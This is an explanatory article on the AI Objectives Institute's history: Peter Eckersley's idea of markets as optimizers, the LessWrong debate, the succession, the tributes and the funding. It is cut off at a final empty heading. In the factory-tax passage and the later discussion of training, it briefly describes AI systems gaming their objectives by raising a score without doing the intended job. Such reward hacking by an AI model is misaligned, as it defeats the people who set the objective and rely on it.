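# The AI Objectives Institute after Peter Eckersley: succession, tributes and the founder's agenda, 2022 to 2026

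## What Eckersley wanted the institute to do, in his own words

The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) is a small nonprofit research laboratory in the United States that works on the goals of AI and economic systems. The Australian computer scientist Peter Eckersley co-founded it in 2021. He died on 2 September 2022, before he could carry out his plan for its leadership, and Deger Turan, Brittney Gallagher and Colleen McKenzie took over the institute. One of the clearest accounts of what he wanted it to do, in his own words, is a pair of comments he left on a web forum.

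Eckersley worked from 2006 to 2018 at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in San Francisco, where he became chief computer scientist. He helped start Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections, and Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers. From 2018 to 2020 he was the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil-society groups together on AI policy. He was also a visiting senior fellow at OpenAI. In *About Peter Eckersley*, on his homepage, he listed his current post as co-founder and chief scientist of AOI, "a new non-profit organization to work on artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism".

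AOI was still new in 2021. Its tax filing for that year, which Cause IQ's *Ai Objectives Institute* reproduces, lists two employees and expenses of about $86,000. Eckersley appears as president and chief science officer and Gallagher as secretary, both with modest pay. The vice president, Anders Sandberg, and the treasurer, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, were unpaid. Civic Intelligence's *Peter Eckersley*, a page that collects nonprofit filings by officer, lists Eckersley as working 30 hours a week. It is harder to establish how much the staff had grown by mid-2022. The filing also gives AOI's mission as helping people choose better objectives for "large-scale systems such as AI, markets, and bureaucracies". In his forum comments, Eckersley tried to explain the idea that connects these three things, which are rarely listed together.

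### Markets as optimizers

An objective function is the quantity that an optimizing system works to increase or reduce. For a chess program, it might be the chance of winning. Eckersley started from the idea that a market can also be treated as a system with an objective. He didn't describe the mechanism in his comments, but the usual explanation is that firms that make money grow, firms that lose money close, and investors move their savings from unprofitable firms to profitable ones. The market gradually shifts towards whatever is profitable, even though nobody in it chose that goal for the market as a whole.

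Eckersley argued that some of the harm markets do comes from "missing components of the objective function that those markets are systematically optimizing for". Economists would call many of these harms externalities, because they fall on people outside the transaction. AI researchers see the same pattern in badly specified rewards, where an agent rewarded only for one task can damage anything the reward leaves out. Eckersley had helped build SafeLife, a benchmark that tests learning agents for such side effects.

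If a term is missing, the obvious repair is to add it. Governments do this with taxes, subsidies and regulation. Private bodies do it with product labels and with the environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets that companies adopt. Eckersley insisted that his argument was no reason to dismantle markets or capitalism. He wanted "an algorithmic approach to whether and how to add those missing incentives". The "whether" matters because he thought such repairs had a significant chance of doing unintended harm. The main route he named was Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people or systems gain by raising it. He admitted that AOI had probably under-emphasized this at first. He held that when a market intervention misfires in this way, the failure is "deeply analogous to AI safety failures".

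A small example shows how the steps connect. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and the factory is not Eckersley's.

A factory can run a dirty process that earns $100,000 a month and does $60,000 of harm to people downriver, or a clean process that earns $70,000 and does $10,000 of harm. The owner runs the dirty process because it earns more and nobody charges the owner for the harm. After subtracting the harm, the dirty process is worth $40,000 a month and the clean one $60,000, so the market has produced the worse outcome.

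The government now adds the missing term with a tax equal to the harm. The dirty process leaves the owner $40,000 and the clean one $60,000, and the owner switches. (The tax only moves money from the owner to the treasury, so it drops out of the total for everybody.)

But a tax inspector can't see harm. She can only see the reading from a sensor on the outflow pipe, so in practice that reading is what gets taxed. For $15,000 a month, the owner can go back to the dirty process and send most of the waste through a second pipe with no sensor. The reading stays at the clean level, and the owner takes home $75,000.

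| Monthly figures, in thousands of dollars | Earnings before tax | True harm | Harm the sensor registers (and tax) | Owner's profit after tax | Total for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty process | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Clean process | 70 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Dirty process with second pipe | 85 | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

The total for everybody is now $25,000, which is lower than before anyone thought of a tax. Without the tax, the owner would never build the second pipe, since it would cost $15,000 a month and bring in nothing. An AI system trained to raise a score can go wrong in the same way, by finding something that raises the score without doing the job the score stood for.

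This doesn't show that the tax was a mistake. If inspectors find the second pipe one month in ten, a fine of more than $150,000 each time makes the clean process the better choice again. If no such fine is available, the case for the tax depends on the probability *p* that the owner finds the dodge. With the tax, the expected total in thousands is 60(1 − *p*) + 25*p*, or 60 − 35*p*. Without it, the total is 40, so the tax is worth having only if *p* is below 4/7, about 57%. Two people may care about the river equally and still disagree about the tax. Someone who puts *p* at 20% expects a total of 53 and supports the tax, while someone who puts it at 80% expects 32 and would leave the factory alone.

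Eckersley wrote that left and right disagree over economic policy partly because they hold different Bayesian priors, or starting probabilities, about what usually goes wrong. One side expects a market to optimize for the wrong outcome, while the other expects a bureaucracy to do damage by meddling, by accident or on purpose. He thought it very likely that both happen at some rate, and said AOI's goal was to reduce both rates.

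This account is attractive but probably takes too charitable a view of politics, since it treats much of the dispute as a difference in forecasting. Eckersley did acknowledge that some of the dispute had other sources. He distinguished disagreements about which goals a society should pursue, which he called object-level politics, from disagreements about how to choose economic goals. He said AOI would try to avoid strong views on the first but might carefully take positions on the second.

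His earlier research makes the plan look harder than the comments do. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, written while he was at the Partnership on AI and EFF, Eckersley argued that objective functions run into practical and conceptual difficulty when a system must pursue several independent goals that can't be reduced to one another. The paper's subtitle is "or why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is one kind of objective function). In the factory example, charging the owner $60,000 assumes an exchange rate between the health of people downriver and the factory's earnings. If no rate is correct, somebody has to choose one, and there is no complete objective function from which the market has left something out. Eckersley didn't connect the two arguments in the forum. But his homepage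 lists the role of uncertainty in the ethical objectives of powerful optimizing systems among his research topics, so he would probably have wanted whoever sets the tax to remain somewhat uncertain about the target.

### The exchange with Mowshowitz and Wei Dai

The comments were a response to an attack. AOI had applied for money to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a philanthropic grant process in which several "recommenders" assess applications and wealthy funders decide how far to trust each recommender. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) reports that the round for the second half of 2021 had six recommenders and endorsed a grant to AOI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The process favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about, so a grant can go through even if another recommender thinks it harmful. One of the six,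 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the grant to AOI was harmful.

Mowshowitz published his account of the round in December 2021, as *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. He named AOI but would not link to it, because he does not send attention to things he considers negative. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked why he rated the institute so badly, Mowshowitz answered that its principle was to bring AI under democratic control and then "force AI to enforce their political agenda". He objected to anyone doing this, whatever their agenda, on the grounds that it turns AI into a prize for factions to fight over. He also strongly opposed the particular agenda he took AOI to have.

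Eckersley replied under his initials, in comments all written during the last nine months of his life. His first comment was conciliatory, and in it he said AOI had most likely explained itself badly. He said the group was "trying quite hard to avoid having an inherent object-level political agenda" and wanted input from people with different politics. He also granted that Mowshowitz might have deep and reasonable criticisms, and offered a conversation to find the cruxes, the points on which their disagreement depended. His second comment set out the argument about markets, misfires and priors.

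Mowshowitz apologized for the slow answer and agreed to a call. He expected that they disagreed about more than politics, and added that if AOI really had no political agenda, its communications were highly misleading. Neither man reported in the thread whether the call took place.

Mowshowitz had a point about communications. The reader who had questioned him found the phrase "through democratic consultation" on one of the institute's web pages, and Eckersley's own homepage spoke of "transformations of capitalism". Another reader in the thread, who was not hostile, warned that anyone who says capitalism could be improved risks being suspected of hiding a more radical plan. That reader pointed to *Inadequate Equilibria*, which had not alarmed anyone although it criticizes existing institutions, and which uses the vocabulary of academic economics.

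Eckersley's denial that AOI had a fixed set of political goals to load into AI also answered only half of the charge. He did not address Mowshowitz's more basic objection, that nobody should try to steer AI through a collective political process at all. If anything, his remark that AOI might take positions on how to choose economic goals confirms that the institute meant to do work close to what Mowshowitz wanted everyone to avoid.

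Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early proposal for digital money and a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, raised a different objection. He could make little sense of the framing. He argued that a designer sets an AI system's objective function, but a market has no source code in which anyone could set or change one. He described a market as a group of people who each pursue their own interests and trade voluntarily. In his view, bad outcomes come from game-theoretic dynamics that keep these people from reaching Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Dai asked Eckersley to explain his view or point to existing writing on it. He also asked how well Eckersley knew the large economics literature on market failure and government failure, and how AOI's approach compared with it.

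Eckersley never explained on the forum where a market's objective is located or what AOI would add to a century of welfare economics. His LessWrong account, pde, has only two comments, both in the exchange with Mowshowitz. The missing answer about welfare economics seems more serious for a new institute, because textbooks already cover both taxing polluters for the harm they cause and the ways regulation fails.

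Eckersley could have replied to the first point that a market does have an objective in a limited sense, although nobody wrote it down. Economists have proved that under ideal conditions, with no externalities and nobody large enough to move prices, a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with richer people given more weight. Pollution breaks those conditions, and "a missing term" is then a fair description of the problem. But Eckersley's account still leaves out something that Dai's includes, which is that the people who would add the term are also players in the game, with their own interests.

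Later research has also weakened the other side of Dai's contrast, the idea that an AI system's designer simply sets its objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training does not reliably produce a model that satisfies the objective function it was given. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, the training data are finite, and the training procedure stops short of the best solution. These errors guarantee some systematic deviation from the objective, however well the designer wrote it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) draws on economics to compare specifying a reward for an AI with writing a contract, which can never cover every case. It concludes that AI agents are optimizers, but that nobody can be sure what they are optimizing.

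This supports Eckersley's parallel but weakens his remedy. If a designer with full access to the code can't dictate what a trained model ends up pursuing, then a market's lack of such code makes it less different from an AI system than Dai supposed. For the same reason, identifying the missing term and adding it may not make a neural network or an economy pursue it.

### The commitments

Four commitments in these texts are definite enough to compare with what AOI did later:

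- To treat markets and AI systems as two cases of one problem, so that lessons about repairing the objectives of one carry over to the other. Work on AI alone would keep only half of this.
- To reduce both market failures and regulatory failures. Eckersley gave neither priority, and a programme that only proposed new interventions would fall short of what he described.
- To take no organizational stand on object-level politics. The exception he kept for himself, on how economic goals should be chosen, is wide enough to cover a good deal of work on democratic decision-making, including Talk to the City, AOI's later tool for summarizing what large groups of people say.
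- To seek input from people of differing political views. Eckersley made this promise to a critic and followed it at once with an invitation to talk.

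## The handover and the tributes, as friends and colleagues told them

In late August 2022 Eckersley tried to hand over the presidency of AOI, one of his two posts there. Andy Greenberg described the attempt in *A privacy hero's final wish*, a WIRED article of March 2023.

### The call to Turan

About a week before he died, Eckersley called Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, and asked him to become AOI's president. Eckersley had cancer and couldn't run the institute during treatment, but he meant to come back as chief scientist. He told the board that Turan would be president. Turan accepted only after Eckersley's death on 2 September.

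This all happened very fast. A writer using the name technicalities (2022), in *Peter Eckersley (1979-2022)*, a tribute posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after Eckersley's death, wrote that he was diagnosed only a week before he died. One commenter had met Eckersley at a conference in late July, where they discussed their current and possible projects, and remembered his enthusiasm. None of the September tributes mentions an earlier search for a president. Eckersley probably chose Turan within days, and he expected to return to work and be able to change his mind.

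His sister, Nicole Eckersley, gave the same outline six months before WIRED did. In *Peter Eckersley's Legacy*, a GoFundMe appeal from the week after his death, she wrote that he had already arranged for Turan to take on much of his outward-facing role while he looked after his health and, like WIRED, that he planned to continue as chief scientist. She was raising money for AOI, so she had a reason to make the succession sound orderly. But Turan had no record at AOI to defend yet, which makes it less likely that someone made the story neater afterwards.

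The two accounts differ on how settled the handover was. Nicole Eckersley never used the word "president", but her phrase "lined up" suggests an agreement, while Greenberg says Turan agreed only later. Both could be accurate if Peter Eckersley had settled on Turan, who had not yet decided.

Either way, Eckersley was planning for an absence. He had found someone to run AOI and deal with the outside world, and had kept the science for himself. When he died, nobody he had chosen was left to lead the research. His sister saw this at once, and wrote that AOI needed to cover the chief scientist's role and should next find several talented people who could each take on part of his work. Turan was therefore Eckersley's chosen successor as president, but not as head of research.

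Greenberg also reports that Eckersley left an unfinished will giving AOI his assets in the United States. California normally requires a will to be signed by its maker and two witnesses, so this one may not have been legally binding. It is still good evidence of what he wanted, and it supports his sister's statement that his last wish was for AOI to continue. Her appeal doesn't mention a bequest, but that may mean very little, since a family can rarely promise anything from an estate a week after a death.

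The best evidence that Eckersley asked Turan to lead AOI is a recording of the call in which he recruited Turan. According to Greenberg, the audience at Eckersley's memorial heard it in March 2023. Without it, the evidence would be the word of Turan, who got the job, and of a family that wanted AOI to survive. The recording leaves little reason to doubt the offer, but it can't show what Eckersley would have asked for if he had known he was dying.

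### What people remembered in September 2022

The tributes began within hours. Seth Schoen, EFF's first staff technologist and Eckersley's colleague there for years, broke the news on the Let's Encrypt support forum. In *Peter Eckersley, may his memory be a blessing*, Schoen (2022) credited him with leading EFF's part of the project and merging teams from EFF, Mozilla and the University of Michigan.

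Most of the writing that followed was about encryption. In EFF's tribute, its executive director, Cindy Cohn, traced the near-universal encryption of web traffic back to work Eckersley started. By 2021 about 90% of web page visits used HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages. Cohn recalled that he used a drawing from the Snowden leaks, in which a smiley face marked the point where encryption was removed, to build the coalition behind Let's Encrypt. She also wrote that his passion could lead him to "step on toes and gloss over problems", which is almost the only criticism in any of the tributes. She remembered a gazebo he secretly built on EFF's roof. Micah Lee, in *Stories about Peter Eckersley*, described it as surprisingly large and recalled that it went up just before Eckersley left on a sabbatical, so the executive director had to ask everybody about it.

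The Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, published *Remembering Peter Eckersley*. It covers his work on the software that lets a website obtain its certificate automatically and his years on the group's board, where he turned up to meetings with helmet hair, but it doesn't mention AOI.

Julia Angwin, the founder of the newsroom The Markup, remembered Eckersley as a collaborator. They met in January 2010 at a government event on privacy, where he gave a talk on hidden tracking. That day he had published Panopticlick, a tool that showed people how their browser settings identified them, and she wrote that it did more to make tracking real than anything she had been planning. Their work later overlapped on AI. Angwin's team at ProPublica had found that risk scores in a Florida courtroom overpredicted future arrests of Black defendants. Eckersley then worked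 on a report that set out ten minimum requirements for such tools and raised the question of whether courts should use them at all. Her piece mentions AOI only as the subject of their last video call.

The Effective Altruism Forum gave most space to his AI work. The user technicalities described it as a bridge between AI ethics and AI safety, two fields that often stay separate. The same user reported that Brian Christian dedicated his book *The Alignment Problem* to Eckersley, who had convinced him the problem was real. A commenter, Esben Kran, recalled a long conversation at Eckersley's home about using incentives to align the people who make decisions for a society, which is recognizably AOI's subject. Another commenter wished for the institute "to live on and be positively transformative".

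The people who praised Eckersley and the people who had hopes for AOI overlapped only a little. The praise came from a large community that could point to a finished achievement, while the hopes came mostly from his family and a few people in AI safety. None of those who had hopes for AOI named a paper or tool it had produced, which is unsurprising for an organization so small and new. The tributes are therefore strong evidence that Eckersley could finish a huge, unlikely project, but weak evidence that AOI would do well without him.

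They also disagreed about what AOI was. Schoen, who came closest to Eckersley's own account, wrote that AOI existed to examine the parallels between bad outcomes that emerge in economies and in machine learning. technicalities found it notable for mobilizing people who already worried about corporations maximizing profit. In *Peter Eckersley, co-creator of Let's Encrypt, dies at just 43*, an obituary written for the security company Sophos, Paul Ducklin (2022) quoted AOI's slogan, "our goal is better goals", and took it to mean picking the right social and economic problems for AI to solve.

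The oddest description came from EFF's Cohn, who called AOI a collaboration between major technology companies, civil society and academia. That fits the Partnership on AI, where Eckersley had worked before, much better than it fits a tiny laboratory, and she probably confused the two. EFF's memorial page for Eckersley says instead that he founded AOI to study and call attention to malicious uses of AI, but his argument didn't depend on malice. Eckersley had conceded to Mowshowitz that AOI had probably explained itself badly, and these descriptions from his colleagues of twelve years suggest he was right.

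Several tributes also call him AOI's founder, though he was a co-founder. This small error makes AOI look like one man's project and makes it easy to overlook Gallagher, who was there from 2021.

The accounts differ on his age. The Markup and Ducklin gave it as 43, and so did Schoen at first, relying on a new Wikipedia article. A commenter on technicalities' post found a birth date of 15 June 1979 on Facebook, and technicalities noted the irony of digging through a privacy advocate's "data exhaust". That date matches Ducklin's remark that Eckersley turned 43 shortly before midsummer's day. The Wall Street Journal printed 44, and on 17 September Schoen added that the family had confirmed this and given 1978 as the year of birth. The reports that gave 43 may all have rested on one Facebook profile, and Eckersley, who spent years fighting online tracking, had little reason to fill it in accurately.

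### The memorial at the Internet Archive

On 4 March 2023 Eckersley's friends and colleagues gathered for a symposium at the Internet Archive, a digital library in San Francisco. Greenberg reports that the event was also a soft launch for AOI, where the team showed early prototypes. Nicole Eckersley closed the symposium with an appeal to the audience.

One of the speakers was Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. In *Remembering Peter Eckersley*, Ord (2023) called the event the "official memorial service" and did not mention AOI. He had met Eckersley twenty-six years earlier in an underground computer room at the University of Melbourne, where he noticed that the stranger next to him had somehow turned his screen purple and gold. They became friends through late-night conversations about science,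 ethics and the far future. When Ord started Giving What We Can in 2009, Eckersley was one of its 23 founding members.

Ord's eulogy mentions in passing that Eckersley moved his PhD from computer science to law after Ord left for Oxford in 2003. Eckersley wanted to work out how an economic system built for physical goods could be remade for songs, stories and ideas, which anyone can copy for free. He was trying to repair a market's incentives long before he turned to AI. The remark is the eulogy's most useful evidence of what he wanted from AOI. It suggests that the economic half of the institute's programme was close to the centre of his interests, and that dropping it would have meant dropping something he had cared about since his twenties. Ord was not promoting the institute, so his remark deserves more weight than a similar one from its staff.

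Ord, a friend of twenty-six years, also said he never found out exactly what form Eckersley's ideal future would take, beyond freedom, wonder, friends and beauty. If he did not know, the people who took over AOI had no ready description of it to work from.

Ord described Eckersley as the missing node at the centre of a network, a man who had spent his life introducing people who didn't know they needed each other. He asked the audience to honour Eckersley by continuing to make such introductions.

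Combining the memorial with a launch made sense because the people most likely to help AOI were already in the room. They were also there to mourn a friend, so they were unlikely to ask whether his institute had an answer to Wei Dai's question about welfare economics. The goodwill AOI gathered that day was real, but an outsider can infer almost nothing from it about the quality of the plan.

*AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), a short notice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), appeared two days after the memorial. It repeats WIRED's account of the handover, so it isn't independent evidence of it. It also quotes WIRED on AOI's purpose, which was to leave AI's progress unrestrained but steer it away from destructive forces such as the climate crisis, income inequality and "rampant nationalism". Many people would regard opposition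 to income inequality or nationalism as the kind of political agenda that Eckersley had disclaimed. Even if the examples were the reporter's, they gave a suspicious reader the same impression that Mowshowitz had formed in 2021.

### Money and honours in his name

The GoFundMe appeal is the only fund that clearly carries Eckersley's name. It raised $29,007 of its $50,000 target from 99 donors, enough to cover roughly four months of AOI's spending at the 2021 rate. The total leaves out some memorial giving, because Nicole Eckersley asked anyone giving more than $10,000 to contact AOI directly. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that sponsored AOI, took the donations because AOI couldn't yet accept them easily.

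Her description of the work she was raising money for differs from her brother's. She described it as defining goals that would improve humanity and translating them into something an AI can work towards. The aims she listed were a framework on AI morality and safety, guidance for policymakers, published research and collaboration across disciplines. She didn't mention markets, apart from a reference to "the simplest shopping cart optimiser". Her version is also closer to Mowshowitz's charge than to Eckersley's reply. It would be unfair to read a grieving sister's appeal as a research programme, but it was probably the introduction to AOI for some of the thousands of people who knew Eckersley's name from his privacy work.

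There doesn't seem to be a prize or fellowship named after Eckersley. His main later honour was his posthumous induction into the Internet Hall of Fame, which the Internet Society runs. The Hall of Fame's *Champions of Internet Security, Accessibility, and Global Connectivity* (2023) announced nine inductees, including him, at a virtual ceremony on 26 September 2023. His citation is for helping to spread HTTPS across the web. His Hall of Fame biography mentions AOI in one sentence, as an organisation he co-founded in 2021.

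## Who led and funded the institute after 2022

Eckersley had been president and chief scientist of AOI. After he died, the institute split its leadership between a president, Turan, and an executive director. Gallagher, the surviving co-founder, was executive director in March 2023, and Colleen McKenzie held the post later. In April 2024 Turan became chief executive of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. It is hard to establish what happened to his AOI presidency after that.

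| Date | Posts at AOI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Eckersley is president and chief science officer, Gallagher secretary, Sandberg vice president |
| After 2 September 2022 | Turan accepts the presidency |
| March 2023 | Turan is president and Gallagher executive director |
| April 2024 | Turan becomes chief executive of Metaculus |
| 2024 tax return | Turan, Gallagher and McKenzie are all on the board |
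| February 2025 | AOI still calls Turan its president |
| By December 2025 | Philip Moreira Tomei is director of research |
| By September 2026 | Allegra Cohen runs Talk to the City |

### Turan's two jobs

Most of the short biographies of Turan put his time at AOI in the past. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, he was president of AOI before he joined Metaculus in 2024. The Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* says he was AOI's "first President and CEO". The headline of *Vehbi Deger Turan (Deger)*, a profile from the AI safety research training programme MATS, gives him both jobs at once, but the text below it puts AOI before Metaculus.

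Two other sources indicate that Turan held both jobs at once. *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, introduces him as chief executive of Metaculus and president of AOI. The episode's page promotes a third-quarter forecasting tournament, so the episode probably dates from the summer of 2024, a few months after he joined Metaculus. AOI still called him president in February 2025.

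More sources use the past tense, but the three biographies are not independent. All three credit Turan with Talk to the City, which they describe in the same words as a platform that "strengthens communication between under-resourced communities" and officials. Their descriptions of his earlier company, Cerebra Technologies, are also nearly identical. They are probably all based on one text that Turan or Metaculus supplied, and a text written to introduce the head of Metaculus would naturally treat AOI as a previous job. The Foresight Institute is wrong to call Turan AOI's "first President", since Eckersley had that title in 2021, although Turan may well have been the first person AOI called its chief executive.

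AOI is probably right about who its own president was. Its tax return for 2024 supports this, since Impala, a database for organisations that seek grants, lists Turan among AOI's board members for that year. He therefore probably kept the title of president for at least ten months after he moved to Metaculus. It is not known whether he has since given it up, or when.

Turan is much less likely to have kept doing the work. On 5 June 2024, two months into his job as chief executive of Metaculus, Turan (2024) announced that it would make its software open source in the third quarter of the year. Such a large change would have left him little time to run a second organisation. The pay figures fit this too. Lucido Data, a site that summarises nonprofit tax returns, reports that AOI's highest-paid officer in 2024 was its executive director, at $163,347. So from April 2024 at the latest, the executive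 director probably ran AOI day to day, and Turan was a president who helped from outside.

It is less clear who led the institute before April 2024. The Foresight Institute credits Turan with building the team and raising money, and Nicole Eckersley had expected him to take over her brother's outward-facing work. Gallagher may have run the office throughout. Lucido Data lists chief executive pay of $113,558 for 2023 but doesn't name the recipient, and at AOI the title could refer to either Turan or Gallagher.

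### From Gallagher to McKenzie

McKenzie took over from Gallagher as executive director at some point after March 2023, but neither the available summaries of AOI's tax returns nor its partners' pages give a date or a reason. Lucido Data reports that the executive director earned $163,347 in 2024 but doesn't name them, so it is unclear who held the post that year.

McKenzie was certainly prominent at AOI before the earliest record of her having a title there. The Foresight Institute's *Colleen McKenzie*, an undated page for a workshop talk, introduces her as a product manager with eight years of experience at startups and large companies, who had developed software, designed interfaces and managed corporate operations. At the workshop, she spoke for AOI about how technology could help large groups deliberate. In *Colleen McKenzie*, a transcript on archive.tw, a Taiwanese archive of public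 conversations, she explains AOI's intentions for Talk to the City. She mentions work that a team called Recursive Public did "last year". That project ran in 2023, so she was probably speaking in 2024.

The 2024 return lists both Gallagher and McKenzie as board members. If McKenzie had already become executive director by then, Gallagher had stayed on the board after giving up the post, which would suggest a fairly amicable change. If McKenzie took over later, the return is not evidence of how the change happened. It is also unclear whether McKenzie is still executive director in late 2026, because the evidence of the institute's activity this year doesn't include an executive director's name.

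Turan and McKenzie had both built products before they came to AOI. Turan's company had sold forecasts of public opinion and consumer demand to governments, hedge funds and retailers. Eckersley had built products too, but he was also a researcher with his own theory of the institute's purpose.

### The team and the board

AOI grew from two employees in 2021 to nine core contributors in March 2023. Some of the nine may have been unpaid or part-time. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, described AOI as having a network of volunteer researchers from leading AI laboratories, working with product builders and experts in psychology, political theory and economics.

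Philip Moreira Tomei, AOI's research director and former policy lead, is the closest thing to a successor to Eckersley as chief scientist. In his MATS profile, *Philip Moreira Tomei*, he writes that he leads research at AOI and works on the "societal and economic effects" of AI. He has a background in cognitive science and dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time, and has written about the financialisation of risk. His experience is closer to the economic half of Eckersley's programme than Turan's or McKenzie's is. But the profile shows only that he was research director by December 2025. If nobody held the post before him, AOI may have gone as long as three years without a head of research.

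In 2025 AOI also advertised for a program director for Talk to the City. It hired Allegra Cohen. According to Aspen Digital's *Allegra Cohen*, she came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, where she started and ran a portfolio of projects on curating knowledge collaboratively. She has a doctorate in computational modelling from the University of Florida. Turan's biographies credit him personally with developing Talk to the City, so giving the tool its own director separated it from the presidency.

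Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist who spent many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was AOI's unpaid vice president in 2021 and stayed on its board. He and Gallagher are the clearest links between Eckersley's institute and the later one. Lucido Data counts six officers in the 2024 return, but Impala names only three people, so the full board for that year is uncertain.

### The grants

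Most of AOI's known funding comes from Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public table of every grant it has recommended lists four to AOI, all from Tallinn.

| Round or date | Donor | Amount | Recipient of the payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | $485,000 | Foresight Institute | General support |
| First half of 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF | $492,000 | The Goodly Institute | General support |
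| October 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $500,000 | Not stated | Talk to the City and Moral Mirror |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $538,000 | AOI | General support |
| 2026 | Tallinn, through SFF | $312,000 | AOI | General support |

The first grant, which Mowshowitz opposed, seems to have been almost the only money AOI had. Cause IQ lists AOI's 2021 contributions as $436,500, exactly 90% of the $485,000 grant. A charity that accepts a grant for a smaller group usually keeps a percentage as a fee, often 10%, so the match is probably not a coincidence. AOI's only other income that year was one dollar from investments. If the other recommenders had agreed with Mowshowitz, Eckersley would have had very little money to start with, and Turan would have inherited very little. AOI spent less than a fifth of the money in 2021 and ended the year with $350,812.

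Cause IQ also lists a payment of $35,063 from the Foresight Institute but doesn't give the year. If the grant made up all the contributions in the 2021 accounts, this payment wasn't among them, so it probably came later. It may include the memorial donations that the Foresight Institute collected for AOI after Eckersley's death, but the label "General Sponsorship" is too broad to confirm this.

Tallinn continued to support AOI after the change of leadership. He gave slightly more in 2023, under Turan, than in 2021, and more again in 2024. Tallinn's grants after Eckersley's death total $1,342,000. They are better evidence of outside support than the goodwill at the memorial, because the fund assesses dozens of applicants against one another and could have given the money to others. They still reflect the judgement of only one donor and his advisers.

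Tallinn's grants were for general support, which let the institute choose its own work, so they put no pressure on it to drop Eckersley's interest in markets. The Future of Life Institute's $500,000 was for two software projects. That gave AOI a financial reason to put tools first when it had no known head of research to argue for anything else. The Future of Life Institute published the sum as an "amount recommended", so AOI may not have received all of it.

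By 2024 AOI depended less on Tallinn. Impala lists $1.8 million in income for that year and a largest grant of $538,000. That is the same amount as Tallinn's grant, which would make him the source of about 30% of the income. Impala names Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy USA and the Foresight Institute as funders. All three sometimes pass on money from other donors, so Tallinn's grant may have come through one of them. These summaries don't name a source for more than a million dollars of the year's income. The Future of Life Institute's grant could account for part of it, as could money that the Goodly Institute had been holding for AOI.

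The rest could include Eckersley's bequest, but the available figures don't show one. The 2021 return covers a year when he was alive, and the summaries of the 2024 return don't break down the contributions. A bequest would more likely appear in the returns for 2022 or 2023.

### Tax status and accounts

Other charities handled AOI's early grants because of its legal status. Holdings, a directory of nonprofits, lists September 2024 as the date of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling that recognised AOI as a public charity, and the donation site Every.org gives the same year. Yet AOI had filed a charity's tax return for 2021, which the IRS received in November 2022, two months after Eckersley died.

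These dates are compatible, because a new American charity can file returns while its application for recognition is pending. The taxpayer number on the 2021 return is also the one in the 2024 directories, so AOI didn't start again as a different organisation. SFF's payments also fit the later date, since they went through other charities in 2021 and 2023 and directly to AOI from 2024. Cause IQ's page on AOI doesn't fit, because it marks the institute as eligible for tax-deductible gifts even though the page's last logged update was in December 2023. AOI may have had some earlier recognition, or Cause IQ may have updated that entry later without logging it. AOI may also have lost and regained its status, but Holdings records no revocation.

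By 2024, AOI was much larger than the organisation Eckersley left. Its accounts show spending of about $1.1 million that year, roughly thirteen times as much as in 2021. The executive director's pay alone was nearly twice what the institute spent in its first year, but that ratio is high only because first-year spending was so low. Lucido Data finds that most of AOI's salaries fall within the middle half of what similar Californian organisations pay for the same roles.

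The mission in the newer records has hardly changed since 2021. This is weak evidence that the work stayed the same, because an organization can change its work without updating its mission statement. AOI's profile on Every.org lists "free markets", alongside public input and cooperation, among the ways it hopes to reach its goals, which might have reassured Mowshowitz a little.

### Activity in 2026

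AOI was still operating in 2026, though it sent newsletters less often. Reletter's listing for *AOI's Newsletter* shows issues in September and December 2024, June 2025 and February 2026.

The most recent dated sign of AOI's activity is a $312,000 grant from Tallinn. In the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said it expected to publish its main recommendations in September 2026, and its home page now describes them as final. AOI received nothing from SFF in 2025, and the new grant is 42% smaller than the one in 2024. The round distributed $63.64 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate. Many organisations in the round received money from both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but AOI received it only from Tallinn.

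At AOI's 2024 rate of spending, $312,000 would last between three and four months. The institute's net assets, $1.5 million in its 2024 return, would cover about 16 months without new income. If the return covers the calendar year, that money would have run out around April 2026. If AOI's financial year starts in September, as Impala lists it, the money could last until about the end of 2026. Either way, AOI probably needs other donors or a smaller budget to continue for long.

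## What the team built and published, compared with the founder's plan

In February 2023, five months after Eckersley died, AOI restated its agenda in a whitepaper called *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*. It then explained its choice of projects in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the post, AOI kept Eckersley's idea that solutions to problems in technical systems might carry over to social systems, and vice versa, and referred readers to the whitepaper for details, but it did not mention markets.

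### The restated agenda

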